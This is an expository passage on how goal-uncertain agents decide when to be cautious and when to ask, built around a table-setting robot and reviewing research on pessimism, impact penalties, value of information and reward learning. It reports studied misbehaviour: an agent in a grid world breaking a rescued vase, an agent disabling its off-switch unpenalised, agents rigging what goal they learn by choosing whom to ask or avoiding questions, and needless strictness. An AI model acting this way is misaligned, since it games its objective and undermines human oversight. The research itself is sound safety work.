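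In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Michael Cohen (2020) acknowledges that nobody could run the agent in full and that practical approximations might lose the guarantees. He also doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Less pessimistic agents can outperform a mentor in principle. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever its β.

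Two world-models that differ only in their rewards can represent two candidate goals. Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn which goal is right because it receives a reward after every action. The table-setting robot gets no such signal during the run, so it has no guarantee of eventually doing as well as its mentor.

### A bound on the chance of harm

Another approach leaves the choice of policy alone and tries to veto dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, considers a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. For any δ, the following bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

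true probability of harm ≤ max [P(theory) × P(harm | theory)] / (δ × P₀)

The maximum is over all theories. P(theory) is a theory's current probability, and P₀ is the true theory's starting probability. The bound holds because the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall below a fraction δ of its starting value.

Suppose the permissive candidate is true and had a prior probability of 0.7, and δ is 0.05. Suppose also that only the "touch nothing" candidate, which has a probability of 0.001, implies that fetching the plate does harm. The bound is then 0.001 / (0.7 × 0.05), or about 3%, so a designer who tolerates a 5% chance of harm could allow the trip. Unlike maximin, this method gives an improbable candidate little influence.

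The weak point is P₀, the true theory's initial probability, which a designer who doesn't know which theory is true has to guess. If the guess is one in a million, a theory that predicts harm with certainty needs a probability of only one in ten million to push the bound above 1, where it provides no information. A second version of the method discards theories below a cutoff. If the cutoff is less than δ × P₀, the true theory survives with probability at least 1 − δ, so the largest harm probability among the remaining theories is a valid bound. Choosing the cutoff also requires guessing P₀.

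### Keeping options open is a different kind of caution

People also use "conservative" for agents that avoid large changes to their surroundings. Turner and colleagues developed such a method, called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent has one main reward, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary goals. Before each action, it estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing, and subtracts a penalty:

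score = main reward − weight × (total change in ability / total ability)

The agent doesn't try to satisfy the auxiliary goals, and the true goal need not be one of them. Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random. They reasoned that an action that damages the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably damage its ability to pursue the true one.

Preserving options can lead to the opposite behavior from obeying the strictest candidate. Bringing the bowl before the plate permanently violates candidate 1, so a strict robot never does it. But doing so hardly affects what the robot can do afterwards, so an agent that preserves its options might well bring the bowl alone. It would be much more reluctant to do something that might smash the plate, even if every candidate allowed it.

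Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds where an agent could, for example, get a crate stuck in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. An ordinary learner caused the side effect in three of the five. An agent that planned ahead with the penalty got the best outcome in all five. In the crate test, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough.

The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. If it counted only decreases, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since an agent that stays on can achieve more. The results also depended on the reference point. When the agent compared its situation with what would have happened if it had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. It stopped doing this when it instead compared each action with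 doing nothing at that moment.

This kind of caution can also lead to inaction. In these worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which reduced the agent's ability to achieve anything else to zero. Reaching the goal was still worth 0.33 with a weight of 0.67, but its value was negative with any weight above 1, so the agent never finished. Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, doubts that either pessimism or a penalty on impact can rule out every catastrophe and still leave an agent useful enough to compete with other methods.

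Preserving options works well for the soup because the host can still ask for a plate after the bowl arrives. It works less well when the host notices the mistake too late, or when the right goal requires a large and permanent change.

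## When a question is worth its price

A robot that always puts the plate down before the bowl can serve dinner for years without finding out whether it has to. Suppose the host watches every run and says whether it was acceptable. Both candidates accept plate-then-bowl, so a truthful host approves of it whichever candidate is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the strict candidate after one approval is

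(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The agent is still where it started, and more approvals would not change that. An agent that obeys the strictest candidate and never asks can therefore stay needlessly strict forever. The host may not point this out, since people complain about a missing plate but seldom mention an extra one.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a runaway train that someone can divert to another track. One candidate goal is to save as many people as possible, and the other is never to divert the train into anybody. Both goals lead to the same choice if one of the tracks is empty, or if fewer people are on the current track than on the other. A learner could collect any number of human verdicts on these cases without learning which goal is right. To find out, it has to ask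 about the rarer case in which there are people on the other track, but fewer than on the current one.

The host's plate-first dinners counted as evidence for the strict candidate because the size principle assumes that the teacher chose them from everything acceptable. The robot chooses its own runs, so the same inference doesn't apply to them. If the robot counted its approved dinners as demonstrations by the host, it would double the odds of the plate rule every evening and become certain of the rule because of its own habit.

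### What an answer would save

Suppose the robot can ask whether the plate has to go down first, and the host answers truthfully. As before, D is the loss from a violation and c is the loss from needless strictness. Without an answer, the best the robot can do is take the smaller of the two expected losses, pD and (1 − p)c. With an answer, it loses nothing. So

value of asking = min(pD, (1 − p)c)

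The robot should ask if this value is greater than the price of the question, which might be the host's annoyance at the interruption. With D = 10 and c = 1, the values are:

| Probability of the strict candidate | Loss if permissive | Loss if strict | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1/11 (about 0.09) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
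| 0.5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The value of asking peaks at p = c/(c + D), the threshold at which the robot switches between the two policies. If the question costs 0.2, the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.02 and 0.8. If it costs 0.5, the robot should ask only when p is between 0.05 and 0.5, and if it costs more than 0.91, the robot should never ask.

A question isn't always worth more when a mistake would be more serious. If D rises from 10 to 1,000 at p = 0.3, the value of asking stays at 0.7, because the robot would fetch the plate anyway and the answer can only save it an unnecessary trip. When the candidates are nested and the robot can always satisfy the strict one, a question is never worth more than c.

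A robot with a pass-or-fail objective, for which c is zero, therefore has no reason to ask about nested candidates. If its designers want it to ask, they have to penalize needless strictness or, as the MIT group did, make it ask under a separate rule.

Questions are worth more when the candidate goals conflict. Suppose the host either insists on a fork, with probability 0.3, or can't have one on the table, with probability 0.7, and either mistake means a loss of 10. Neither choice is safe under both goals, so without asking, the robot does best to leave the fork in the drawer, for an average loss of 3. A truthful answer would prevent that loss.

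Statisticians call this quantity the *expected value of perfect information*. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain how public-health researchers can use it to decide which uncertainties to study before choosing a policy. For any number of policies and candidates, the formula is

value of asking = Σ P(φ) · max V(π, φ) − max Σ P(φ) · V(π, φ)

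In the first term, the robot chooses the best policy for each candidate separately, while in the second it chooses one policy for the whole belief. In the saucer example, a robot that knew the true candidate would score 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12 on average. Without an answer, the robot does best by bringing the bowl alone, which has an expected score of 9.6, so the answer is worth 2.4.

A compromise like the saucer can partly replace a question. If the two candidates were equally likely, an answer would be worth 4 to a robot without a saucer and only 2.5 to a robot with one.

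A designer who distrusts the belief can still use the formula to rule out some questions. The value of asking equals the expected regret of the best policy. The robot can keep its expected regret to 2.67 under either candidate by choosing at random between the saucer and the bowl alone. So an answer is worth at most 2.67, whatever the belief, and a question that costs more isn't worth asking.

### Questions that change nothing

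An answer has no value if the robot would do the same thing whatever the host said. For instance, once the plate is on the table, the candidates no longer differ, so the robot gains nothing by asking whether the plate had to come first.

The robot can also learn a lot from a question that isn't worth asking. Suppose the host needs the plate first if the dinner is formal or the tablecloth is delicate. These conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.2, so p is 0.36 and the robot plans to fetch the plate. If it asks whether the dinner is formal, a "yes" would raise p to 1 and a "no" would lower it to 0.2. Both values are above 1/11, so the robot would fetch the plate either way and asking saves nothing. On average, the answer would still remove about 39% of the robot's uncertainty about the plate, measured as entropy.

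But the robot could ask about the tablecloth as well. With probability 0.64, the host says "no" to both questions and the robot saves the trip. Together the questions are worth 0.64, but neither is worth anything alone, so a robot that values questions one at a time would ask neither, even if asking took almost no effort.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method, which helps assistants built on language models decide whether to ask, is short-sighted in this way. The assistant lists several guesses at what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how well it could act with that answer. It asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of acting at once. Looking only one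 question ahead keeps the calculation manageable, but it can miss pairs of questions like those about the dinner and the tablecloth.

A question is pointless when the environment rules out every situation in which the answer would matter. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that compares its current formula with a rival by searching for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. If it finds one, it asks the teacher to judge that run, which eliminates at least one of the formulas. If no such run exists, it drops the rival without asking. In a simulated taxi, for example, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver the passenger" are different formulas, but no run can distinguish them because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up.

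In four simulated environments, Roy and Huang's learner dropped about 300 such rivals per run and needed an average of 2.5 questions after its first ten labelled runs. It identified all 16 targets, apart from differences that could never matter in those environments. People would probably have to answer more questions, because the teacher was a program that never made a mistake and the learner was given the length of the target formula to within one symbol.

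### One answer for many dinners

The host's answer is useful at later dinners too. If the robot would otherwise repeat the same choice for N dinners and learn nothing, an answer at the start is worth N times as much. At p = 0.3, that is 7 for ten dinners and 70 for a hundred. A question that would be a nuisance at a single dinner can easily be worth asking if the robot will serve the host all year. Jackson and colleagues make the same adjustment in health research by multiplying the value per person by the number of people the decision will affect. They warn that this number is uncertain.

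The multiplication assumes that the robot has no other way of finding out. But if the host complains the first time a needed plate is missing, the permissive policy risks losing D only once, as we saw earlier, so

value of asking = min(pD, (1 − p)Nc)

With the usual numbers, the value of asking grows by 0.7 per dinner to 2.8 at the fourth dinner, then reaches 3 at the fifth and stays there. Beyond that point, the robot could leave out the plate and wait for the complaint, so asking only avoids the loss from a possible first mistake.

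Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether assistants take into account a user's ability to correct a wrong answer. Simulated users asked ambiguous questions, and in one version of the test they could correct wrong answers. With one small language model, the assistant that based its decisions on the value of asking asked fewer questions when corrections were available, while assistants that used other methods asked more. It also needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

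Real tasks are rarely as simple as N identical dinners. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that see an action's reward only if they pay a fee, and ask what that information is worth in the long run. They report that the exact answer is intractable even for "multi-armed bandits", so they relied on heuristics. In these simple problems, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs.

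### How the robot chooses its question

In the training paper, Shah and colleagues use a rule that doesn't need D or c. The robot asks by performing a run and letting the teacher judge it. It chooses the run by *uncertainty sampling*, a standard technique in machine learning in which a learner asks about the case it is least sure how to label. The method goes as follows:

1. The robot starts from a belief over candidates, which it has formed from a few demonstrations. For each way a run could end, it works out the probability that the teacher would accept the run.
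2. It selects the ending whose probability is closest to one half.
3. It replaces its usual rewards with temporary ones. The selected ending earns 1, the stages on the way there earn 0, and everything else earns −1.
4. It plans with these rewards and performs the run from start to finish.
5. The teacher says whether the run was acceptable.
6. The robot updates its belief and repeats the process until it has used up its questions. Then it goes back to its usual rewards.

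In the table example, a run can satisfy both candidates, only candidate 2, or neither. These endings have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, so the robot selects the second. Fetching the plate first would remove the difference between the candidates, so it earns −1, as does touching the fork. The robot therefore places only the bowl and stops.

Candidate 2 becomes more likely if the teacher accepts the run, and candidate 1 becomes more likely if the teacher rejects it. A completely reliable verdict would settle which candidate is correct. The method is convenient for engineers because only the rewards in the planning problem change, so they can use the same planning algorithm for asking and for doing the task.

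### Being unsure and having something at stake

Uncertainty sampling favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict, but the value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. The two criteria agree when D and c are equal, because the threshold c/(c + D) is then one half. But with D = 10 and c = 1, an answer is worth 0.91 when the robot is 91% sure that the bowl alone is acceptable, and only 0.5 when it is 50% sure.

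The difference matters when the robot has several doubts. Suppose it gives the plate rule a probability of 0.1, with D and c as before, and gives a probability of 0.5 to a rule that the napkin goes down before the spoon. A mistake about the napkin in either direction means a loss of only 0.2. A run that breaks only the napkin rule has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable, and a run that breaks only the plate rule has a 0.9 chance. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects the question about the napkin, even though its answer is worth 0.1 and an answer about the plate is worth 0.9.

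Uncertainty sampling also has no stopping rule. Some run always has the probability closest to one half, however little is at stake, so someone has to set the number of questions in advance, as Shah and colleagues did in their experiments.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method, which considers the stakes, with two that ignore them and rely on uncertainty. One of these chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty, and the other kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level. With GPT-5.4-mini and users who could not correct a wrong answer, all three methods gave similarly correct answers, but the two that relied on uncertainty asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as theirs. A language model played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people would mind the extra questions.

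A designer may still have good reasons to use uncertainty. Reddy and colleagues describe the value of information as the ideal way to choose questions, but they could not compute it for the complicated environments they had in mind, where the agent may also face new situations later, so they used uncertainty and three other rough substitutes. In a case as small as the dinner table, though, a designer who can estimate D and c even to within a factor of two would probably do better to use those estimates.

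### Asking by doing

When the robot tests the plate rule by serving only the bowl, it does exactly what a bold robot would do. In a training session nobody eats the soup, and a rejected run takes only the time needed to clear the table. At a real dinner, the test has an expected loss of pD, which is 3 in our example, and the robot recovers that loss only if it will serve at least five dinners. If the loss from a violation were 10,000 instead of 10, it would need to serve at least 4,286. If a violation could injure someone, the robot shouldn't test the rule this way.

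Uncertainty sampling doesn't account for the harm a question can do. Shah and colleagues ran their simulations in a world with places to visit and threats to avoid. If a robot is unsure whether something is a threat, the most informative run may go straight into it, which is harmless in a simulation.

The simplest alternative is to ask in words before acting. An agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, or show the person an imagined run. Reddy and colleagues' system takes the last approach. It learns a model of how the world responds to actions, uses it to generate hypothetical behavior, and has a user label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The system deliberately makes some of the imagined runs terrible so that it can get examples of unsafe states without visiting them.

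In a simple navigation task, this system learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent trained on its labels never entered one. The older methods in the comparison didn't learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The users were simulated here too. The method is also not fully safe, because the system needs recordings of behavior to learn how the world works, and Reddy and colleagues collected theirs by having agents act at random. They note that safe demonstrations by an expert could be used instead.

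Imagined runs have to be realistic enough for a person to judge. A host can easily picture a bowl without a plate, but may find it much harder to assess a picture of a robot arm halfway through an unfamiliar movement.

### Two demonstrations and a few questions

Shah and colleagues first tested their method in simulation, with up to five places to visit and up to five threats. In each run they drew a true specification at random and gave the robot two demonstrations that satisfied it. They then compared three ways of continuing:

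- the robot chose its questions by uncertainty sampling;
- the robot acted at random and the teacher judged the result;
- the teacher gave further demonstrations and the robot asked nothing.

The experiments covered every number of additional runs from one to six, with 200 simulations for each, and all three learners received the same number of runs. Accuracy is the number of clauses that a candidate shares with the true specification divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over the robot's belief. A score of 1 means that the robot is certain of the right formula.

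The learner that chose its questions had the highest median accuracy, and its lead grew with the number of runs. Random questions reduced the robot's uncertainty more slowly than the other two methods did, presumably because a run of random actions is often wrong under every candidate, so rejecting it is as uninformative as approving plate-then-bowl. Learning from demonstrations alone produced the misplaced confidence described earlier. Shah and colleagues report in their results section that the questioning learner outperformed the others, but their abstract describes its advantage over demonstrations more cautiously, as "equivalent or greater similarity".

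A robot can have a high accuracy score and still act as strictly as before. In the fork, bowl and plate example, the two candidates share two of three clauses, so if candidate 2 is true, a robot with the original belief of 0.3 and 0.7 already scores 0.9. Under the belief-weighted rule, that robot would still fetch the plate every time.

In the user study, people taught a real robot to set a table with five objects. Fifteen took part in person. Because of the pandemic, another twelve took part remotely and gave the robot commands over a video link. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three runs that the robot had chosen. The robot then performed three test runs.

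| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the task required | All five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order | Dinner plate, then bowl; fork and knife optional; no small plate |
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| True specification ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top-ranked formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Median accuracy of the final belief | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The median accuracy over both tasks was 0.83, and the robot never set the table incorrectly in its test runs, which numbered 81 if every participant saw all three. That is impressive after five runs of teaching, but it isn't good evidence that the questions helped. No comparison group gave only demonstrations, and a robot that follows the belief-weighted rule avoids errors by obeying every restriction on its list, whether or not the questions taught it anything.

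The better test is whether the robot learned which restrictions it could drop. Task 2 matters most here because the fork and knife were optional. A robot that wrongly believed the fork was compulsory would put it out every time and never make a visible mistake. The true specification ranked first for only two of the six people who taught this task. The accuracy figure is also very uncertain because there were so few participants, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.99.

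Three questions may be too few when several objects are optional, or the robot may sometimes have been better off with another demonstration. In *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, a doctoral thesis by the training paper's first author, Shah (2021) lets the robot choose between requesting a demonstration and asking the teacher to judge its own attempt. Demonstrations are useful when the teacher takes care to pick informative ones, but Shah reports that a robot with this choice could still converge on the true specification when the teacher didn't. If a host always puts the plate down first, for example, the robot could stop requesting demonstrations, set down only the bowl, and ask whether that is acceptable.

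## Choosing few questions, and how asking can fail

With the fork, the bowl and the plate, the robot has only one rule to find out about. In an ordinary building it may have dozens, because somebody may object to it moving any box, opening any door or walking on any carpet. Few users would answer a question about each. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) combines a strict default with a few questions. The robot changes nothing without permission and asks for the permissions that could help it most.

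### Locked until the user says otherwise

In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. The robot can also go through door 1, which is already open, and then open door 2. Some boxes stand between the two doors, so it has to move box 1, move box 2 or take the longer way around them all. The boxes might contain something fragile. The building also has a third box and a third door.

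Zhang and colleagues describe the building by its *features*, such as the cleanliness of the carpet or the position of a box. The robot sorts them into three groups:

- *free* features, which it knows it may change, such as its own location and the switch;
- *locked* features, which it knows it must not change;
- *unknown* features, which may be either.

The carpet, the three boxes and the three doors are all unknown, so there are 2⁷ = 128 candidates, one for each way the user might lock some of them and free the rest. The strictest candidate locks all seven. A *safely optimal* policy is the best policy that obeys it:

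choose π to maximize V(π), where π never changes a locked or unknown feature

In this building the strict policy fails because every route to the switch either dirties the carpet or opens door 2, so the robot needs permission for at least one of these.

### Which features are worth a question

To find out which permissions could matter, the planner works out the best route under different sets of locks.

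| Locked features | Best route left | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move box 1 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, boxes 1 and 2 | Around the boxes | Door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | |

A feature is *relevant* if at least one of these best routes changes it. The carpet, door 2 and boxes 1 and 2 are relevant. Box 3 and door 3 are not, because none of these routes changes them, so permission to touch them wouldn't help the robot.

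The four relevant features can be locked or free in sixteen combinations, but the planner only has to solve the five in the table. For example, if the user locks only box 1, the robot crosses the carpet just as it would with no locks. The saving varies by building, and in the worst case the work doubles with every relevant feature.

### The question with the smallest worst regret

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user once and ask about k features. Let Q be the features it asks about and C the unknown features that the user really considers free. After the reply, the robot may change only the features in both sets, along with those it already knew were free. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best policy at that point. The largest regret of a question is

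regret(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)], over all questions Q′ of the same size and all sets C

and the robot asks the question for which this number is smallest. Here minimax regret selects only the question. It needs no probabilities, unlike the value-of-asking formula.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a greedy method chooses badly. With three carpets and k = 2, it asks about carpets 1 and 2, although 1 and 3 are the better pair. These route costs produce the same result: 0 for crossing carpets 1 and 2, 0.1 for crossing carpet 1 and walking around carpet 2, 1 for crossing carpet 3, and 2 for avoiding all the carpets.

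| Carpets the user allows | Cost after asking about 1 and 2 | Cost after asking about 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only 3 | 2 | 1 |

The greedy method finds the best route, which crosses carpets 1 and 2, and asks about those carpets. Its largest regret is 1, which occurs if the user allows only carpet 3. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 limits the regret to 0.1, because carpet 3 is a fallback if the user forbids carpet 1, while permission for carpet 2 would save very little. If the user allows each carpet independently with the same probability, the greedy question does better on average only when that probability is above about 0.91.

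Comparing every possible question would take too long when there are many features. The search therefore goes as follows:

1. Start with any question about k features, and find the route that the robot would most regret not being able to take after asking it.
2. Put the features in the question and the features which that route changes into a pool.
3. Do the same for every other k-feature question that can be formed from the pool, adding features as they turn up.
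4. When no new features turn up, choose the question with the smallest regret.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no question outside the pool can do better. They also prove that the worst case always has a simple form, in which the user allows exactly the features that one best route changes. The regret can therefore be written as

regret(Q) = max [V(π′) − V(best policy using only permissions in Q that π′ also needs)]

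where the maximum is over the best routes π′ that change at most k unknown features. In the carpet example, the route across carpet 3 is the worst case for the greedy question, so carpet 3 enters the pool and the search finds the better pair.

### When careful choice helped

The researchers tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot started in one corner and had to reach a switch in the opposite one. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square had a random penalty between 0 and 1. The left column and top row never had carpets, so the robot always had a safe route. Before moving, it could ask one question about k carpets.

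The search found a question with the smallest possible regret in every case that the researchers could check by brute force. When the robot could ask about only a few carpets, the greedy method often chose just as well. When it could ask about nearly all the relevant carpets, even random questions did well. Careful choice helped most when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant, which gives 210 possible questions.

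Asking a poor question cannot make this robot unsafe, because the robot plans its route separately and keeps every feature locked unless the user has freed it. If it wastes its question on box 3, it gets a permission it won't use and follows the same route. A designer can therefore use a rough search to choose questions in a large building and lose only some efficiency. The robot that tests the plate rule by serving the bowl alone doesn't have this protection, since the test may break the rule.

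### When the robot has no safe route

The 2018 method improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts without one, and it can't just stand still because it has to reach the switch. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user. It has a probability that each feature is free and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

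One of the paper's examples has two routes that share a feature. Suppose both cross the same carpet, and then one needs the left door and the other the right door. The carpet is free with probability 0.5 and each door with probability 0.6. It is better to ask about the carpet first, even though the user is more likely to say yes to a door, because a locked carpet rules out both routes at once. This order takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with the doors.

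The robot can stop asking once it knows whether a safe route exists. One exists if the robot has permission for the carpet and for one of the doors, and none exists if every route has a locked feature. Zhang and colleagues score each question by its expected progress towards both results. The carpet scores 0.75 and each door 0.5, so the robot asks about the carpet first.

This score doesn't always lead to the fewest questions. If the carpet is almost certainly free (0.9) and each door almost certainly locked (0.1), the robot still starts with the carpet and asks 2.71 questions on average. With a more elaborate score, which estimates how many questions remain, it starts with the doors and asks 2.09. Both scores came close to the minimum number of questions in 200 random trials for each setting, on grids with up to 14 carpets. Calculating the exact minimum took about 41 seconds per question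 with 14 carpets.

Both papers assume that the robot has the right list of features and that the user understands them and answers correctly. The guarantee that a poor question does no harm also depends on these assumptions.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose two people share the house, one who always wants a plate and one who never does. If the robot treats whatever it hears as the goal, it can avoid the trip to the cupboard by asking the second person. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles which career is the goal. The example assumes that banking is the easier goal, so success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

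If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get a reward of 10 by asking the mother. Asking her is still better even if it reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, since 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. The child then accepts a lower reward under both goals in order to be given the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the goal it will learn on average:

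average goal under π = Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h) · R

The sum is over every goal R and every history h of actions and answers. With the two disagreeing parents, the average is "banker" if the child asks the mother and "doctor" if it asks the father, so the process is riggable. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the average is half "banker" and half "doctor" whichever parent the child asks, so the process is *unriggable*.

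That isn't quite enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each goal is still equally likely, but now the agent only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

A stronger condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, and the answers are merely evidence about those facts:

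P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), over the possible worlds μ

The parents meet this condition if they are certain to agree, because either parent's answer then reveals the same fact. A robot that updates its belief about a fixed specification by Bayes' rule also meets it. At p = 0.3, a truthful answer moves the robot's belief to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, so its expected belief is still 0.3. The robot can choose a more informative question, but it can't expect to push its belief in the direction it prefers. This requires the robot to have an accurate model of the people it asks. If one housemate says "no plate" out of politeness whatever the host wants, the robot has to know that the answer contains no information.

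Armstrong and colleagues propose making a riggable process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the agent *would have* learned under a fixed default policy. In their grid world, the agent starts one step from the father and two steps from the mother, who is in the other direction, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. They trained an ordinary learner, whose goal was the first answer it heard, and a counterfactual learner, whose goal was what the mother would have said if asked. They judged both by the mother's answer.

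| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Reward | Counterfactual learner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
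| Certain to agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for a robot that is supposed to ask when it is unsure. Until the ordinary learner asks, it treats the two goals as equally likely, so the money appears to be worth 5 before the step penalty. It can predict that the answer would make the money worthless, so it avoids asking.

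Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who use this remedy therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a serious limitation for anyone who expects to discover mistakes later.

Zhang and colleagues' robot could have the same weakness if several people can unlock features. A planner that could predict their answers would ask the person who minds dirt least whether it may dirty the carpet. The robot's designers could prevent this by putting one person in charge of each feature.

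### Wrong answers and tired users

People also misunderstand questions. Suppose the host gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever candidate is true. At p = 0.3, the robot would fetch the plate if it couldn't ask, so only the answer "no plate needed" can change what it does. If the robot acts on that answer, it saves c when the host is right and loses D when the host is wrong:

value of a fallible answer = (1 − p)(1 − e)c − peD

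If the result is negative, the robot should ignore the answer, and the value of asking is zero. With D = 10 and c = 1, the value falls from 0.7 for a perfect answer to about 0.52 at an error rate of 5% and 0.33 at 10%. The question isn't worth asking if the error rate is above 19%.

Reliable answers matter more when the stakes are higher. With D = 1,000, the value falls to zero when the host is wrong about once in 430 answers. So a robot that might injure someone shouldn't relax a rule because of one casual "that's fine".

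Asking two people can help. At an error rate of 20%, a single answer is worth nothing, but two independent answers are together worth 0.33 if the robot leaves out the plate only when both people say it can. Asking the same host twice probably adds much less, because someone who misunderstood the question once is likely to misunderstand it again.

A robot that treats every permission as certain also takes more risk on routes that need more permissions. If each permission has a 5% chance of being mistaken, the route past box 1 and through door 2 has almost a 10% chance of changing something the user wanted left alone. The route around the boxes needs only one permission, so it may be the better choice even though it is longer.

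*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that buys answers from experts and learns a rule for correcting each expert's answers before using them. It predicts how much error will remain after correction, then decides whether to buy. The paper's bound on regret counts both badly chosen purchases and errors made while learning the corrections, but it assumes that the best correction for each expert is a fixed rule. An expert who becomes careless late in the day could break that assumption. A household robot may also lack the data to learn the corrections, since it would need to find out which of the host's earlier answers were wrong.

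The robot also has reason to avoid trivial questions because they can make the host answer carelessly. If a string of them raises the host's error rate from 5% to 10%, the plate question loses more than a third of its value. When deciding whether to ask a question, the robot should therefore consider the harm to later answers as well as the annoyance.

Asking is also less valuable when the answer is slow. If the robot loses 0.1 for every minute it waits, it should wait at most seven minutes for a perfect answer worth 0.7, and less if the interruption itself causes a loss. It loses less by waiting if it can meanwhile do something useful that every candidate allows, such as folding the napkins. An answer that comes too late for this dinner may still help with the next one.

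### When the true goal is missing from the list

None of these methods leads the robot to ask about a possibility it hasn't represented. If the host wants a fork, which both table-setting candidates forbid, a robot using uncertainty sampling will try one only if it has nothing better to test, and the value-of-asking formula assigns zero value to a question about forks.

Missing features cause the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues mention that a cat may escape if a robot leaves a door open. If the robot's features include the door but not the cat, it may ask whether it can open the door, and the user may say yes, assuming it will close the door again. The user answers honestly and the robot obeys, but it leaves the door open and the cat gets out. Zhang and colleagues suggest handling this case with a further category of *revertible* features, which the robot may change as long as it restores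 them by the end, but someone still has to think of that category.

A surprising answer can show that the robot's candidates leave something out. Suppose the host rejects a run with the plate and then the bowl, which both candidates accept. If the robot allows for occasional mistakes by the host, the rejection is equally unlikely under both candidates, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at 0.3 and 0.7 and the robot acts as before. It can notice the problem only by checking how unlikely the answer was.

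One reply is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the robot gives that option 0.05, expects it to lead to a rejection half the time, and thinks the host makes mistakes 1% of the time. After the rejection, the probability of "none of the above" is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

The robot should then stop choosing between its two candidates and ask an open question, such as what was wrong with the table. The numbers 0.05 and one half are guesses, but even rough guesses let the robot notice a mistake it would otherwise attribute to the host. For this to work, the robot has to show the host some finished tables, including ones it is confident about.

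### Asking less and less often

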